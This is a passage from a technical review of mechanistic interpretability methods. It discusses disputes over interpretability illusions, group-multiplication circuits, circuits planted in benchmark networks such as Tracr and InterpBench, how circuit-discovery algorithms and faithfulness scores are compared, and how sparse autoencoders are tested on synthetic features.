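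Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test is unreliable because it also rejects the correct answer. The output of the three-unit network depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, so it does not change when this total stays the same, as when $h_3$ rises by 2 and $h_2$ falls by 1. The direction $h_3$ partly overlaps with such changes. When Wu and colleagues removed the overlap and repeated the patch from input 5, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so by this standard $h_3$ looks like an illusion even though it carries the signal.

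Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining part to unit length before patching it, which changes the calculation. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the result even worse for $h_3$, but in this network it brings the output back to 5 for both $h_3$ and the suspicious direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the three-unit network, with or without rescaling. It can still be useful in GPT-2, where it gave very different results for the two locations.

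The reply's other objections concern the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4 percent of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that the effect is meaningful. The model initially favors the correct name by about 33 to 1, and the patch reduces this to about 6 to 1, so several components of that strength would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticized a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This is a serious weakness because a direction trained this way may only produce one particular answer.

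Much of the remaining disagreement is about what such a direction means. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported example as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the labels "suspicious" and "faithful" are partly arbitrary in the three-unit network, because rotating its hidden layer makes the suspicious direction play the role of the faithful one. In a real model, though, the rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Both sides could accept that patching the direction changes the output and that the MLP layer contributes little when the model runs normally. The patching result is enough to support a claim about what the network can be made to do, but an explanation of how it normally chooses a name must also account for the MLP layer's small contribution.

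*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a way to measure the gap between these claims by comparing each learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same location. The patch involves no training, so it shows what the network itself produces. For small changes, the effects of separate directions add up to the effect of the whole state. If the whole state changes the output by 1 unit and one direction changes it by 3, the rest of the state must change it by −2.

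In tests on fourteen models, DAS often exceeded the whole-state effect. The usual training objective rewards DAS for changing the output as much as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the network's own effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. However, an excess does not prove an illusion, because the trusted direction in GPT-2's residual stream also exceeds the whole-state effect. The suspicious direction in the three-unit network matches that effect exactly, so the absence of an excess does not rule out an illusion either.

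### How does a network combine two shuffles?

Another dispute shows how researchers can make progress when two explanations both seem to fit. It concerns networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For example, there are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing any two in a row gives the same result as a single one of the 120. The network receives two shuffles and has to output that single equivalent shuffle.

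Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In their account, the network converts both inputs to matrices, multiplies them and picks the shuffle whose matrix matches the product.

Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion, that the networks use cosets. A coset is a set of related shuffles. For example, the 120 shuffles of five cards fall into five cosets of 24, according to where the top card ends up. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second moves the third card to last place, then the combined shuffle moves the top card to last place. Enough facts like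 this identify the combined shuffle, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices.

Stander and colleagues noticed early on that their network's activations were concentrated on particular irreducible representations, the basic ones from which all others are built. This pattern would appear under both the matrix account and the coset account. A unit that responds only to where the top card ends up, as in the coset account, shows it because any function of that position consists of a constant and a single irreducible representation. Stander and colleagues say they became confident in the coset account only after intervening on the network.

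*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then tested how much each explanation accounts for by turning it into a proof of the network's accuracy. Running all 14,400 pairs of five-card shuffles would also prove the accuracy, but it requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. If a unit responds identically to every shuffle in a coset, the proof need only check one shuffle from each coset. Where the explanation doesn't specify what the network does, the proof has to assume the worst case.

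The proofs based on cosets relied on worst-case assumptions so often that they gave no useful guarantee of accuracy. A revised explanation gave meaningful guarantees for a majority of the networks. It uses finite sets of vectors, and each matrix in a representation rearranges the vectors within a set. For shuffles of five cards, one such set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, one for each card. The matrix for a shuffle moves these points onto each other, and the shuffles that move the first point to the third form a coset, so matrices and cosets are both parts of the same structure.

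The interventions supported the coset account in a way that the activation patterns could not, and the proofs then showed that the account was incomplete. A failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is false, since a cleverer proof might succeed. The revised account also did not produce a useful guarantee for every network. Few other disputes will be this tractable, because these networks had a single hidden layer, the task has a complete mathematical theory, and every input can be checked. Even so, Stander and colleagues found the work challenging and the circuits surprising.

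### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some consider a unique mechanism to be the goal, since "how does the network do this?" sounds like a question with one answer. On this view, 45,500 explanations of XOR mean that the criteria for an explanation are too weak. Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, suggest a more modest form of uniqueness, in which researchers work out which changes to a network they can't distinguish with their measurements and treat all of those as one answer. This resembles reporting only the product $\beta\gamma$ in the slot-machine model.

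The choice between two circuits may not matter under conditions where both have let researchers predict and control the network. A pragmatist would say that an explanation only has to be useful, and both circuits are useful there. Outside those conditions, the choice can matter a great deal, as it did with inverse temperatures of 20 and 50. Judging whether a model will remain safe in unfamiliar situations requires predictions outside those conditions.

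Lin and Liu (2026) take a third position in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They want papers that make causal claims to list the assumptions under which the evidence supports the claimed mechanism, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the "John and Mary" circuit, one assumption would be that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway. They borrow the practice from economics, where it has made it clearer what people are disputing, though it hasn't ended the disputes. A LessWrong post, *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, argues that researchers should also disclose how they chose which variables to look for, since they make that choice before they measure anything.

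Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to see how common such disclosure is. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three more did so partially. The only two that clearly separated the measure from the causal claim were critiques of existing methods, one by Makelov and colleagues.

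The audit supports the complaint but does not show how widespread the problem is, because Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had a dedicated section on assumptions. This is weak evidence, since the two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section would not appear. The coders agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57 percent of the time.

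A stated assumption can still be false, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that the lists of assumptions could become boilerplate. Researchers can check some assumptions directly in the network they are studying, but others, such as that the sparsest circuit is the right one, are easier to check in a network whose circuit is already known.

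## Recovering circuits planted in a network

A researcher who wants a network with a known circuit can write the weights directly or train a network to use that circuit. Both approaches start from a short program.

### From a program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One of their programs reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the string "xacx", it works like this:

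| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: is this letter an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2: which positions count? | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Step 3: average of step 1 over those positions | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Tracr determines how the steps depend on each other and what values each can produce, then converts the steps into parts of a network. The first step becomes an MLP layer that acts as a lookup table, outputting 1 for x and 0 for anything else. The other two become a single attention head, because attention heads compute weighted averages over positions. This head gives equal weight to every position up to and including the current one, and none to later positions. At the third position, it averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3.

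Tracr then assigns the pieces to layers, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and fills in the weights. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for whether the token is an x, and one for the fraction. Two of the network's four layers do nothing because the program doesn't need them.

The researcher knows what every part of a compiled network does, but the network is also unusually easy to interpret. Most of its weights are zero, and each variable can be read from its own dimension. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. They add that some methods might fail on these networks because the methods rely on features found only in real ones.

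The researchers also compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, as real networks seem to do. The program above worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A program for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its internal activations no longer matched those of the original. The original network had one dimension for each position a number might move to, while the compressed one apparently stored that position as a single quantity. The training used to compress the network made it more realistic but also changed the mechanism the researchers were supposed to know.

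### Training a network to follow a program

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which makes the mechanism part of the training goal. The researcher assigns each variable in a program to some part of the network. Training replaces a variable's value with the one it takes on another input, and replaces the corresponding activations in the same way. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce any difference between the program's output and the network's.

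One of their examples is a network that says whether two inputs, A and B, are both on. It has two hidden units, one assigned to each input:

$$h_1 = 0.45A + 0.05B \qquad h_2 = 0.05A + 0.5B$$

The network answers yes if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. The total is 1.05 when both inputs, A and B, are on and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. If a researcher runs it on 1, 1 but replaces $h_1$ with its value from a run on 1, 0, the answer should still be yes, because A is on in both runs. But $h_1$, the unit for A, also carries a little information about B. It falls from 0.5 to 0.45, which makes the total exactly 1 and changes the answer to no. The network fails 6 of the 32 possible tests of this kind, and after a single training update it passes them all.

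In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this training swaps activations only in the parts of the network assigned to the program, so other parts can still affect the output. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the network adds up three units with values $3x + 2$, $x$ and $-x$. Only the first unit belongs to the circuit. The other two cancel out, so the network is accurate and every swap of the first unit gives the right result. Yet swapping the second unit alone would change the output.

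Gupta and colleagues' strict version of the training also swaps activations outside the circuit and penalizes any change in the answer. A third penalty keeps the network accurate when no activations are swapped. Components outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, since a swap doesn't change it.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 networks trained this way. One follows a simplified version of the "John and Mary" circuit, and the other 85 follow Tracr programs. The main experiments used 16 of these, including the fraction-of-x program and one that removes repeated letters.

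### Checking the answer key

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the networks actually used the planted circuits. Swapping a single component outside the circuit changed at most 9 percent of answers in any of the 16 networks, and usually none. In networks trained with ordinary interchange intervention training, components outside the circuit often had large effects.

Other kinds of replacement gave mixed results. Replacing one outside component with its average activation had almost no effect, but replacing it with zeros sometimes changed the network's answers. In one network, half of the outside components each changed at least 75 percent of answers when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely correct, but they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Setting a component to zero also removes any constant it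 was adding, which may explain part of the effect.

Replacing every component outside the planted circuit with its average at once also caused problems. Accuracy ranged from 63 to 100 percent in the 14 classification networks. In the fraction-of-x network, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84 percent stayed within 0.25, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Changing so many components at once may put a network in a state it never normally reaches. Still, a planted circuit is less certain to be the right answer than a learning rate set to 0.3 in a simulation.

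The planted circuit is much more clearly separated from the rest of its network than the published "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the GPT-2 circuit affected the answer more than some inside it.

They also checked whether the trained networks resembled ordinary ones. The weights were distributed similarly to those of a normally trained network, whereas many weights in Tracr's networks are zero. They then ran a circuit discovery method at different settings, removed everything outside the circuit it found, and measured the remaining accuracy. These accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 with those from normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's networks. These checks don't show whether the planted circuits themselves resemble learned ones.

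### Four ways to search

Gupta and colleagues compared several algorithms that search for circuits automatically. These algorithms represent a network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

**ACDC** (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backward from the output. It replaces the signal on one edge with the signal that edge carries on a different input, and permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The method is slow because it tests every edge separately.

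**Edge attribution patching** (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the signal by the slope of the output at the signal's original value. Suppose the output is the signal minus 2, or 0 if that would be negative, and patching raises the signal from 1 to 5. The output rises from 0 to 3, but EAP estimates no effect because the slope is 0 when the signal is 1.

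**EAP with integrated gradients** (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points along the way. In this example, the slope is 0 for the first quarter of the distance and 1 for the rest, so the average is about 0.75 and the estimated effect is 4 × 0.75 = 3.

**Subnetwork probing** trains a mask that switches components on or off, with a penalty for keeping too many. An edgewise version masks the connections instead.

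### Marking the results edge by edge

Because the circuit is known, researchers can classify each edge a method returns as a true or false positive. Suppose a network has 100 edges, 10 of them in the planted circuit, and a method returns 12 edges, 8 of them correct. Its true positive rate is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent, and its false positive rate is 4 out of 90, or 4 percent. A looser threshold might return 30 edges, including all 10 in the circuit, which would raise the rates to 100 and 22 percent.

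Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the method's performance. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the circuit is small, a method with a high area can still wrongly include many edges. In a network with 1,000 edges, 10 of them in the circuit, a false positive rate of 5 percent means about 50 wrong edges.

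ACDC did best overall:

| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC's area is larger on randomly chosen networks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 54% | 0.03 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, though 16 networks are too few to rule out a moderate difference. ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, whereas the two methods had performed about equally well in an earlier comparison by ACDC's developers, mainly on circuits found by hand.

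The way the circuits were planted may have favored ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right answer. EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients, while ACDC does not. A poor score might therefore reflect the training procedure more than the method's ability to find circuits in ordinary networks.

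### Other networks, other winners

Later studies have not produced a stable ranking of methods. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested methods on four tasks and five models, including a new network with a planted "John and Mary" circuit. Attribution methods (such as EAP and its variants) and methods that train a mask did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the MIB benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

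Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, matched EAP-IG's accuracy on InterpBench without any interventions. Their method records activations and uses regression to predict each component's activation from those of a small number of earlier components. It takes much less compute than EAP-IG, but they describe its output as a map of which components depend on which, and do not claim that it measures the causal effect of each edge.

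In pretrained language models, two studies reached opposite results:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of the same size. In the four larger models it tested, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 percent of the full model's accuracy and EAP-IG's kept only 2 to 15 percent. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to do comparably well.
- *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested the methods on GPT-2's "John and Mary" task. EAP and EAP-IG each recovered 60 percent of the attention heads in the published circuit, and ACDC recovered 13 percent. ACDC also took 55 minutes, against about one minute for EAP.

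The studies used different tasks, and the second selected whole components instead of edges and reported one run per method. Neither study had a planted circuit to settle the question. *CircuitKIT* also found that a third variant of EAP recovered slightly more of the published heads than the other two but had by far the lowest faithfulness. If the published circuit is roughly right, ranking these circuits by faithfulness puts them in the wrong order.

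### A bad search or a bad score

Circuit discovery methods generally search for circuits with high faithfulness scores, and researchers use the same kind of score to judge the results. A method can therefore return the wrong circuit either because its search missed the most faithful circuit or because the most faithful circuit is not the correct one.

A planted circuit lets researchers tell whether a method returned the wrong circuit because of its search or its score. They calculate the faithfulness of the planted circuit and the returned one at the same size. If the planted circuit scores higher, the search missed a better candidate, and if the returned circuit scores higher, the score is at fault. Cognitive modelers make the same check when they compare the likelihood of the true parameter values with that of the fitted ones.

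Search problems and scoring problems need different remedies. Better software helped to recover the leaky competing accumulator's parameters, but a better search cannot fix a bad score. If a wrong circuit scores highest, improving the search only makes it more likely to return that circuit.

Even a high faithfulness score is ambiguous because, as Mueller and colleagues note, some components of a model push against the right answer. Suppose the full model favors the right answer, "Mary", by a margin of 3, and a circuit that omits those components favors it by 4. A researcher looking for the parts that help with the task would count this as an improvement, but one who wants to explain the whole computation should count it as an error. Mueller and colleagues therefore replace faithfulness with two separate measures.

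Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the score separately from the search. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models for which other researchers had published circuits. For an input $x$, let $p_M$ be the full model's probabilities for each possible answer, and $p_S$ the probabilities when only circuit $S$ runs normally and the signals on all other connections are replaced. Their main measure of faithfulness is

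$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The highest possible faithfulness is therefore 0.

They judged each circuit by its held-out agreement, $Q$, which is how often it gives the same answer as the full model on new inputs. For the Greater-Than task, they counted correct answers instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with higher $Q$ has lower $F$. The two circuits in a pair are the same size, because a larger circuit might do better simply by keeping more of the model.

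### Damaged circuits with higher scores

Geng and colleagues first ran a test without discovery algorithms. They took each known or published circuit and replaced some of its parts with an equal number from elsewhere in the model. Some edits changed a single part and others 75 percent of the circuit. They then compared the edited circuits with each other and with the original.

When the replacement signals came from other inputs, a procedure called resampling, faithfulness misranked 4 to 8 percent of pairs of edited circuits in the four pretrained-model tasks. On Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a phrase such as "from 1741 to 17" with a later year, using zeros instead raised misranking from 4.4 to 53.4 percent. The circuits with the higher scores were on average 26 percentage points less accurate than the circuits they were paired with.

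No type of replacement was worst in every comparison. In comparisons of the published "John and Mary" circuit with edited versions of it, using averages as replacements misranked 34 percent of pairs, while using zeros misranked only 4 percent.

Some damaged circuits outscored a planted one. In an InterpBench network that swaps neighboring items in a list, zero replacement misranked 72 percent of the comparisons between the planted circuit and an edited version. The edited versions that wrongly scored higher had an average $Q$ 61 points lower. Part of this may be specific to InterpBench, whose training never tests the effect of setting a component's output to zero.

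InterpBench's training tests components but not the connections between them. In this experiment, Geng and colleagues also found that keeping only the listed connections could leave out part of the computation. They had to keep every outgoing connection from each planted component, which expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. A method may therefore have lost marks in the edge-by-edge comparison for reporting connections that the network uses.

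### Choosing among real search results

The next experiment used circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edgewise subnetwork probing. Each method ran 30 times on each task. The table gives the percentage of pairs misranked in the four pretrained-model tasks, comparing each method's circuits only with each other:

| Method | Signals from other inputs | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
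| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Two other common scores, based on differences between the right and wrong answers, had similar misranking rates under resampling.

In an InterpBench network that scales a list by its largest element, EAP's circuits agreed with the full network only 26 percent of the time on average, while EAP-IG's circuits and the planted one agreed every time. This looks like a failure of EAP's search. The faithfulness score could apparently identify a good circuit, since it had never misranked the planted circuit against an edited version in this network.

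The first column shows error rates of 13 to 24 percent, but most of these mistakes were small. The average loss in $Q$ was between 0.9 and 2 percentage points, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues measured $Q$ on 100 inputs with three sets of replacement signals each, so for a task with one answer per input, a 1-point gap is three answers out of 300. They measured faithfulness on a different set of 100 inputs, and chance alone would reverse some pairs this close. Chance is a less likely explanation for the mistakes made with zero replacements in the earlier experiment, where the median loss among misranked pairs of edited circuits in the pretrained models was 14 points.

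$F$ and $Q$ can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 55 percent and "John" 45 percent, while one circuit gives "Mary" 95 percent and another gives it 45 percent. The first circuit has the same top name as the model, but its faithfulness is −0.69, compared with −0.02 for the second, whose top name is "John" but whose probabilities are much closer to the model's. Geng and colleagues would call this pair misranked if the pattern held on new inputs. Someone interested in the model's uncertainty could reasonably prefer the second circuit.

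### Putting the original signals back

Geng and colleagues propose another cause, which they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. One circuit may score higher than another because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it reproduces the model's normal answers less well.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a gap in $Q$ of at least half a point and a reversal that appeared on both sets of inputs. They restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits, using the same locations for both circuits wherever both had excluded them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random sets of locations. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking on both the search inputs and the held-out inputs. For 60 pairs, restoring about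 5 percent of the available groups of connections was enough.

Since the circuits themselves had not changed, this is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to these errors, but weaker evidence of how much they contributed. Fifty attempts give the search many chances to flip a close comparison, so a useful control would be to count how many correct rankings the same search could overturn. The restored signals may also supply information that a circuit should have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

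### What agreement leaves out

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that $Q$ measures behavior, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its actual mechanism. For example, one InterpBench network returns the last item of a list and fills the other positions with zeros. Circuits with 75 percent of their edges replaced still agreed with the full network 90 percent of the time. A circuit that always answered zero would agree about 89 percent of the time, because eight of the nine positions are zeros.

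Geng and colleagues always measure $Q$ under resampling, so it also depends on replaced signals. A circuit that still works when given signals from other inputs has an advantage, whether or not it is closer to the real mechanism. The high misranking rates for averages and zeros are therefore partly due to differences between two kinds of replacement, neither of which shows how the circuit operates in its normal surroundings.

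When a circuit has been planted, researchers can check which of its components a method recovered. They can't do this with the same confidence for a published circuit. The published circuit for Docstring, a task about completing the documentation of a Python function, agreed with the full model only 34 percent of the time. The circuits that edgewise subnetwork probing found averaged 37 percent. Without a known mechanism, it is hard to say whether these circuits explain the model better or only score slightly better on the test.

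## Recovering features planted in activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a fitted model, like the reward learner. Its parameters are directions instead of a learning rate, and training adjusts them to reproduce a set of activations. To test whether training finds the right directions, researchers build artificial activations from directions they have chosen and train an SAE on those activations.

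### Activations as sums of directions

These tests assume that each set of activations, written as a vector $x$, is a sum:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Each $f_j$ is a direction that stands for one feature, such as "landmark", and $a_j$ is that feature's strength, which is usually zero and never negative. There are more features ($m$) than dimensions ($n$), so the directions can't all be at right angles, and active features interfere with each other. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

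An SAE computes a strength $z_j$ for each of its latents and multiplies it by a learned direction $d_j$. The sum of these products, plus a constant, is its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The standard training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|\right]$$

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original, and the penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Newer types of SAE limit the active latents in other ways:

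| Type | How it differs from the standard SAE |
|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest latents across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero |
| Matryoshka | Has to reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone, then from larger and larger groups |
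| Matching pursuit | Picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next |

A recovery score should ignore the order and length of the learned directions. The order of the latents is arbitrary, and doubling a direction while halving its strengths leaves every reconstruction unchanged. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) describes a further ambiguity, in which a feature splits into several latents. An SAE might split "landmark" into one latent for towers and another for museums, and a weighted sum of the two would give back the original feature.

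### Scoring the match

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different planted feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs. With $L$ latents and directions of length 1,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, m)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |d_j \cdot f_i|$$

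Suppose an SAE with three latents has matched cosines of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10. It has found two features almost exactly and missed the third, and its MCC is 0.68. An SAE with three cosines of 0.68 would get the same score without finding any feature almost exactly. Counting the features whose cosines exceed a threshold such as 0.8 separates the two cases.

Uniqueness shows whether several latents represent the same planted feature. It is the number of different features that are closest to at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. If two of three latents share the same closest feature, uniqueness is 2/3. A high value doesn't guarantee good matches, because each latent can be closest to a different feature and still be far from it.

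An average cosine also needs to be compared with chance, because in 100 dimensions the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.35.

### Three thousand features in a hundred dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the number and sparsity of the planted features. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

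In one version of the test, every feature was equally likely to be active. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. Feature strengths varied in the same way for all four SAEs, so TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

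In the other version, some features were active on 6 percent of inputs and others on only a few in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones.

The SAEs would score higher if each feature were weighted by how often it appears. If the recovered features were the most common ones, TopK's 43 percent would account for about 99 percent of all the times a feature was active, and the other SAEs' 7 to 9 percent would account for 50 to 59 percent. TopK's result might be good enough for summarizing typical activations, but it would not be good enough for finding a rare, dangerous behavior.

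Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their planted features were active independently of each other, unlike those in real networks, and argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. That isn't certain, because their space is unusually crowded, with one active feature for every 5 dimensions. A typical SAE in their experiments on a real language model had one active latent for every 14. Even if an encoder knew all the true directions and measured how far each input points along them, dozens of inactive features would score as high as a typical active one, because they overlap with the 20 active ones.

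### SAEs with random parts

There is no list of true features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test. They trained ordinary SAEs on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, along with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay random, and training adjusts only when each latent is active and how strongly.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a random pattern in the input, and training adjusts its threshold and its direction in the reconstruction.
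- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned real features, the ordinary version should score much higher. The table shows the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. Probing measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept such as the language of a text, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about Paris.

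| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had one language model describe what activates each latent and another predict from that description which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90 percent accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88 percent for the soft-frozen one.

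Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the handicapped SAEs "match" the trained ones. No single handicapped version comes close on every score, and the headline comparison uses whichever version did best on each. In tests at three locations in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference, because each version had only three training runs.

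The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A minimum cosine of 0.8 lets a latent's direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by raising the minimum to 0.95, which lowers the cosine such a latent can reach to about 0.3. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, but the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

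The results support a narrower conclusion, that an SAE can score well on these tests without learning most of the directions. This also limits what we can conclude about TopK from the tests. Its handicapped versions did nearly as well as the trained one on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that its success with planted features doesn't carry over to real models. But if we can't use these scores to determine whether an SAE has found real features, we can't use them to show that TopK failed to find them.

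### Dogs and golden retrievers

Real concepts overlap in meaning and tend to occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with these properties. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only if a more general one, such as "dog", is also active. Features with the same parent are never active together, and some features tend to be active together even if no hierarchy connects them.

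When features form a hierarchy, an incorrect SAE can score better than the correct one. Suppose the "dog" and "golden retriever" features are at right angles and each has a strength of 1. The correct SAE represents a golden retriever with two active latents, whose total strength is 2. Another SAE might have a "dog" latent and a latent that points halfway between the two features. It can represent a golden retriever with the halfway latent alone, at a strength of 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly, but the incorrect one has a smaller sparsity penalty. Its "dog" latent is also inactive whenever the dog is a golden retriever, a problem called feature absorption.

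Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but a poor MCC. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They seem to exploit accidental overlaps between directions, much as a model with too many parameters fits the noise in a participant's choices.

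They also used the F1 score to measure whether each latent was active at the right times. The score is high only if a latent detects most appearances of its feature with few false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. SAEs with more active latents detected more appearances but produced more false alarms.

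The SAEs had one latent for every four features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has latents. A small SAE can lower its error by blending several features into one latent, so some of the failures may come from its size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem a better SAE should solve.

The ranking of SAE types depends on the details of the test. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, with their own settings and a somewhat different measure of similarity. TopK scored highest, at 0.64, and Matryoshka lowest, at 0.31, each with 20 active latents.

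### Checking the scores

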